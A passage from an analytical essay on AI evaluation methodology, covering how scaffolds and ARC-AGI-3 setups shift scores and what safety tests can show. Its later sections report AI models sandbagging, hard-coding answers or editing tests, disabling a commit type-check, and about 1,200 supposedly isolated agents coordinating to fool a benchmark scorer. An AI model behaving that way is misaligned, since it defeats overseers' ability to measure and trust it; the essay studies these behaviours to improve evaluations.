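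On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low because the fault mainly affected the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point figure could be too high if the fault was more common on difficult questions. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the gap may not come entirely from how the agents planned.

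GPT-5.5's gaps were much smaller, at 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones, and could be largely due to chance.

Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions than Anthropic's two smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Forecasters therefore can't assume that scaffold effects will shrink as models improve, or correct for them by adding the same number of points to every model's score. Rankings may be more reliable than scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable.

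### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The order was less stable on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running it. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide which notes to keep between actions. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

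ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this score with the adapted setup and scored 70.3% with the standard one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

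ARC Prize's table doesn't label the setups, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapted one, since the model scored much lower with the standard one. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 with the adapted setup but trails it by 11 points with the standard one. The adapted setup also leaves almost no room to measure progress. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points with the standard setup but by only 0.1 with the adapted one.

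The same table could mislead a forecaster about the trend. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.9% in September, but the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard setup. That is still a large improvement in two months, but the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the setup.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's private reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard setup discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long.

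A low score with the standard setup can reflect lost memory, a poor choice of notes or weak play. The effort setting also affected scores more with the standard setup. Across effort settings, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one. The second range is narrower partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise.

### Should forecasts use free-choice scores?

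OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the same settings as its products, because they best match real-world use. The same argument could apply to strategy choice, since deployed models also choose how to work. A forecast of their economic effect should then use free-choice scores, especially if choosing well is part of capability.

Free-choice scores are largely the right basis for short-term forecasts, for the same reason that a customer who will let the model choose its strategy should look at them.

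The strategies a model freely chooses on a benchmark may differ from those it chooses at work, where requests are less precise and passing a test is only part of what people want. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Deployed models also don't always choose freely, because companies build products that set part of the strategy.

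Long-term forecasts need more than free-choice scores, which combine competence with strategy choice. A forecaster who has only these scores can't tell whether a recent gain came from further training or from a new default setting, so they can't tell whether the gain is likely to continue.

A common setup also helps in comparing companies. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results both with and without those settings and label them, so readers can pick the one that fits their question.

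| What someone wants to forecast | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| What users will get from a new model | Free-choice success with the product's own scaffold and default settings |
| What a company could achieve with its own workflow | Success with that workflow assigned |
| How much better prompts or scaffolds could add | The gap between free-choice success and success with the best assigned strategy |
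| Whether competence is improving faster | Success with the same assigned strategies across several generations |
| What more spending on each task would buy | Success at several token budgets |

### What an evaluation report should contain

To support all these forecasts, an evaluation report should include:

- Success with each assigned strategy, and how often the model followed the assignment.
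- The frequency of each strategy when the model chooses freely, broken down by task length. A model might work carefully on short tasks and take large steps on long ones.
- Free-choice and assigned results side by side, with the same scaffold, tools and effort setting. For time horizons, this means fitting a separate curve for each condition.
- Success at several token budgets, including the share of runs that the limit cut off. Evaluators should actually rerun the model at some of the smaller budgets instead of calculating all those scores from longer runs.

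When evaluators change the scaffold or default settings, they should run at least one older model on the new setup. For ARC-AGI-3, running GPT-5.6 with the provider adapter on the same games as GPT-6 Astra would show how much the newer model improved under each setup.

These additions would cost money, but an evaluator could limit them to a sample of tasks. METR already makes about 1,000 runs to estimate one model's horizon. Assigning three strategies on 60 tasks, with six runs per strategy on each task, would add 1,080 runs. The standard error of the difference in success rate between two strategies on those tasks would be less than 4 percentage points. A drop of 0.6 logits, as in the invented trend, is about 15 points when success is near 50%, so an experiment of this size would easily detect it.

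## Consequences for safety tests and risk forecasts

Forecasts of AI risk draw on two kinds of safety test. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. Misbehaviour tests measure how often it breaks rules during ordinary work. Both usually let the model choose its approach. A capability test can therefore miss an ability the model seldom uses, and a misbehaviour test can make a model look honest when it is only bad at cheating.

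### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12.

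The successes are strong evidence of ability, whatever approach the models took, but twelve failures are weaker evidence of inability. Suppose a model knows an approach that works 60% of the time but picks it in only 5% of runs, and nothing else it tries works. It will succeed in 3% of runs and has a 69% chance of failing all 12 runs in a test. But an attacker who tells it which approach to use will succeed 60% of the time.

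A small token budget can also hide an ability. McFadyen and colleagues compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, because large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do and small ones what someone with little money could do. They treat their own results as a lower bound, since they used simple, general methods and did not tailor the scaffold to each benchmark.

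Free-choice scores can also overstate ability if the model takes a route the evaluator did not intend. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but some of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions. They passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. A model that looked up a solution might have found it unaided, so the rate at which the models could pass without cheating lies between these figures, if the failed runs would have failed anyway.

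### Underperforming on purpose

A model may also score low because it holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose three models each score 10% on a set of dangerous tasks.

| Reason for the low score | Free choice | Best strategy assigned |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the tasks | 10% | 10% |
| It chooses a poor strategy | 10% | 70% |
| It could succeed 70% of the time but holds back | 10% | Anything from 0% to 70% |

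Evaluators can identify a model that scores poorly because it chooses bad strategies by assigning it strategies instead. This may not help them distinguish a model that can't do the tasks from one that holds back, because a model can hold back with any strategy.

On multiple-choice questions, a model's score can reveal that it is holding back. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a principle that neuropsychologists use to check whether a patient's impairment is genuine. A patient who doesn't know the answers will guess and get some right, so one who does much worse than chance must know the answers and be avoiding them.

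In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to perform at set percentages of their ability on questions with four options. Both normally scored about 97%. When asked for 60%, they still scored 98% and 92%. At the lowest levels requested, both scored 1.2%, although guessing would have given about 25%. If a model avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, a score of 1.2% means it guessed on about 5% of the questions. It would score about 96% if it answered honestly, which is close to both models' normal scores.

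Milder underperformance is harder to spot. Gan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a weaker one, and could bring its score on these questions to within about 2 points of a target. At the lowest scores, up to 97% of its new errors landed on answer D, whereas the weaker model spread its errors over all four letters. Counting letters can catch this pattern, unless whoever lowers the score knows about the check and corrects for it. On tasks that required tool calls, the trained model's errors looked much like the weaker model's. Tests such as Zero Energy resemble those tasks more than they resemble multiple-choice questions, and they have no chance level for a score to fall below.

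### Trying and succeeding

The rate in a misbehaviour test combines how inclined a model is to break a rule with how good it is at doing so:

observed rate = a × c

Here the factor a is the chance that the model tries a forbidden route (strategy choice), and the factor c is the chance that it completes the route once it tries (competence with that strategy). The figures below are invented.

| | Tries | Completes an attempt | Observed rate |
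|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Newer model | 8% | 75% | 6% |

The newer model looks worse, although it tries only 8% of the time, compared with 40% for the older one. Its success rate can't exceed 8% unless it tries more often. A more skilled model that tried as often as the older one could reach 40%.

Testers can also count only the cases they notice. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes counting more reliable by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent has used one.

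### Giving up instead of cheating

An August 2026 experiment tested whether longer tasks lead a model to cheat or give up. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that does not write out its reasoning, had to add an automatic check to a small Python project and then commit its changes (save them to the project's history). The check blocks every commit while the code contains type errors, such as text where the program expects a number. The model could fix the errors, bypass the check, for instance by disabling it, or stop without committing. The researchers ran the task 100 times with each of three error counts.

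| Number of runs | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the errors and committed | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Got round the check | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Stopped without committing | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Stopped without trying any repair (part of the row above) | 1 | 50 | 71 |

The model gave up sooner when there were more errors, after a median of 56 steps with ten errors and 17 steps with 258. It did not detectably cheat more, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 19 percentage points. A tester who looked only at runs that ended in a commit would have seen cheating rise from 25 of 40 commits to every commit, because the honest commits disappeared.

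The researchers then added a note about grading to the version with 258 errors. With a note that only a clean commit would count, the model began a real repair in 1 of 100 runs. With a note that every fixed error would earn credit, it did so in 41 of 100. It never finished a repair, and it bypassed the check in 12 runs under each note.

Restoring the model's effort therefore did not make it cheat more. But partial credit also increases the reward for honest work, so a model that kept trying under all-or-nothing grading, which most benchmarks use, might cheat more than this one did. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task.

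### Cheating that may have moved to harder tasks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test cases and the testing script in the working folder. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems cheated less, and newer ones cheated less than older ones. Across all ten models in the comparison, cheating showed no significant trend over time.

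Gabor and colleagues caution that the decline may not mean that models became less willing to cheat. The problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models met fewer problems they couldn't solve, and the cheating may have moved to harder tasks outside the benchmark. Suppose models always cheat on 10% of the problems they can't solve. A model that solves 40% of a benchmark will cheat on 6% of it, and a successor that solves 90% will cheat on 1%. On a harder benchmark where the successor solves 40%, it will cheat on 6% again.

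In the paper's results for two commercial coding agents, the difference in cheating rates depends on which problems are counted. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) hard-coded expected answers on three and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) on one. But Claude Code had no legitimate, correct solution for 84 problems, compared with 33 for Codex. Claude Code cheated on 3.6% of those problems and Codex on 3.0%, so the threefold difference nearly disappears. There were only four cases of cheating in total, so neither comparison is reliable.

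The definition of cheating matters even more here. Claude Code also submitted 30 programs that relied on rough rules to pass as many tests as possible without solving the general problem, and Codex submitted one such program. Gabor and colleagues class these as misaligned behaviour but not clear cheating. Counting them would make Claude Code look far worse than Codex by either measure.

The reported cheating rate also depends on whether testers count failed attempts. Claude Code wrote three programs with hard-coded answers, and at most one of them passed all the tests Claude Code could see. A tester who counted only successful cheating would have reported a rate of at most 0.7% instead of 2.1%.

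To find out whether cheating has moved, an evaluator could give each model problems that it solves equally often, or make honest success impossible. ImpossibleBench does the latter with test cases that no honest solution can pass, according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), whose own tasks measure how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The kind of impossibility also seems to matter. *EvilGenie* includes nine problems whose tests are wrong or reject valid answers, and GPT-5 cheated on four and Sonnet 4 on three, compared with rates of about 0% and 5% on similar problems in ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to write in an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

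Differences in effort settings also make the trend harder to interpret. Gabor and colleagues ran OpenAI's earlier reasoning models at high effort but GPT-5.5 at medium. The setting can affect cheating, since GPT-5.6-sol read the developers' own fixes much more often at higher effort.

### What a single cheating rate leaves open

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

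The gap between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance, but an average doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of 4% could come from one scenario in which a model always cheats, or from a 4% chance in every scenario. A developer who knew the problem was confined to one kind of situation could look for its cause there.

The rate also doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The newer model may be less willing to cheat, or it may have needed to cheat less often because it could finish more of the tasks honestly.

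A model may also not realise that it is breaking a rule. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its own ability at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model played five games without the program and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, and a model that used the program 30% of the time would still have a 17% chance of avoiding it in all five. Still, the drop from 20 out of 20 suggests that the first result largely reflected how the model read the rule.

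Clear rules don't remove all cheating. In Kouremetis's audit, the strictest instructions reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure. A tester who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues suggest, based on their results on inconsistent errors, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the model to have. In their example, an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who asked experts to rank people, animals, organisations and AI models, and found that the experts judged the more intelligent ones less coherent.

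The forecast combines three premises: errors become less consistent as reasoning and tasks get longer, more capable models will take on longer tasks, and capability alone doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. The first premise depends on models choosing how long to reason, because assigning them more reasoning made errors slightly more consistent in most of the models tested.

In a reply to critics, one of the researchers relied instead on task length and called its link with inconsistent errors "extremely robust". But on the benchmarks, the models determined how many tokens or actions a task took, and the tasks that took more were generally harder. So even if the link is real, it may not show what would happen if people gave models longer tasks made of equally easy parts.

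Other arguments also support the forecast. When Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure, the larger ones learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers also point out that companies train models to make fewer errors overall, but not to make the remaining errors more or less consistent.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the share of error due to inconsistency is little help in judging danger, and that the study comes close to assuming that no model deceives people on purpose. One of the study's researchers replies in the comments that such a model would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias.

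That answer works for a model that deceives in nearly every run. But suppose a model does its job properly in 90% of runs and pursues the same hidden goal in the other 10%. By the study's formula for coding tasks, the error is 0.10, of which bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. The measure would class 90% of the error as inconsistent, as if it came from accidents, even if the model acted purposefully throughout every harmful run. The researcher considers inconsistent misbehaviour less dangerous because it is less likely to persist over time or across copies of a model. That is a good reason to worry less about harms that need many runs to work together, but not about harms that a single run could cause.

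Many runs can also work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and organised joint projects to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. This is consistent with the forecast, which makes an exception for bad goals that training itself rewards. Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make research on such goals relatively more important. But the incident shows that the exception can cover serious and well-organised failures, so "more like accidents" is a poor summary of the risks to prepare for. Hägele and colleagues have since agreed that parts of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

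### What a safety claim should include

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous should rest on attempts in which the evaluator assigns the approach. The evaluator should test every approach that has worked for other models or for people, and report the success rate of the best one. The token budget should be large enough that the success rate has stopped rising. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The claim also needs evidence that the model was trying, and the absence of strange error patterns is not enough.

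Evaluators who make claims about a model's misbehaviour should report how often it tried a forbidden route and how often it succeeded when it tried. They should report the attempt rate separately for tasks the model can and can't do honestly, which they can determine by running the same tasks with the forbidden route removed.

Estimating these figures takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model tries a forbidden route less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 runs with no attempts. If a model tries it in 20 of 1,000 runs, the estimate of how often its attempts succeed can have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

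An evaluator can measure a model's success rate on a forbidden route more precisely by telling the model to take that route in an isolated copy of the environment. This also avoids selection bias, since a model that chooses for itself may try the route only where it predicts success. But a model with permission doesn't need to hide what it is doing, so its success rate may not match that of a model acting against instructions.
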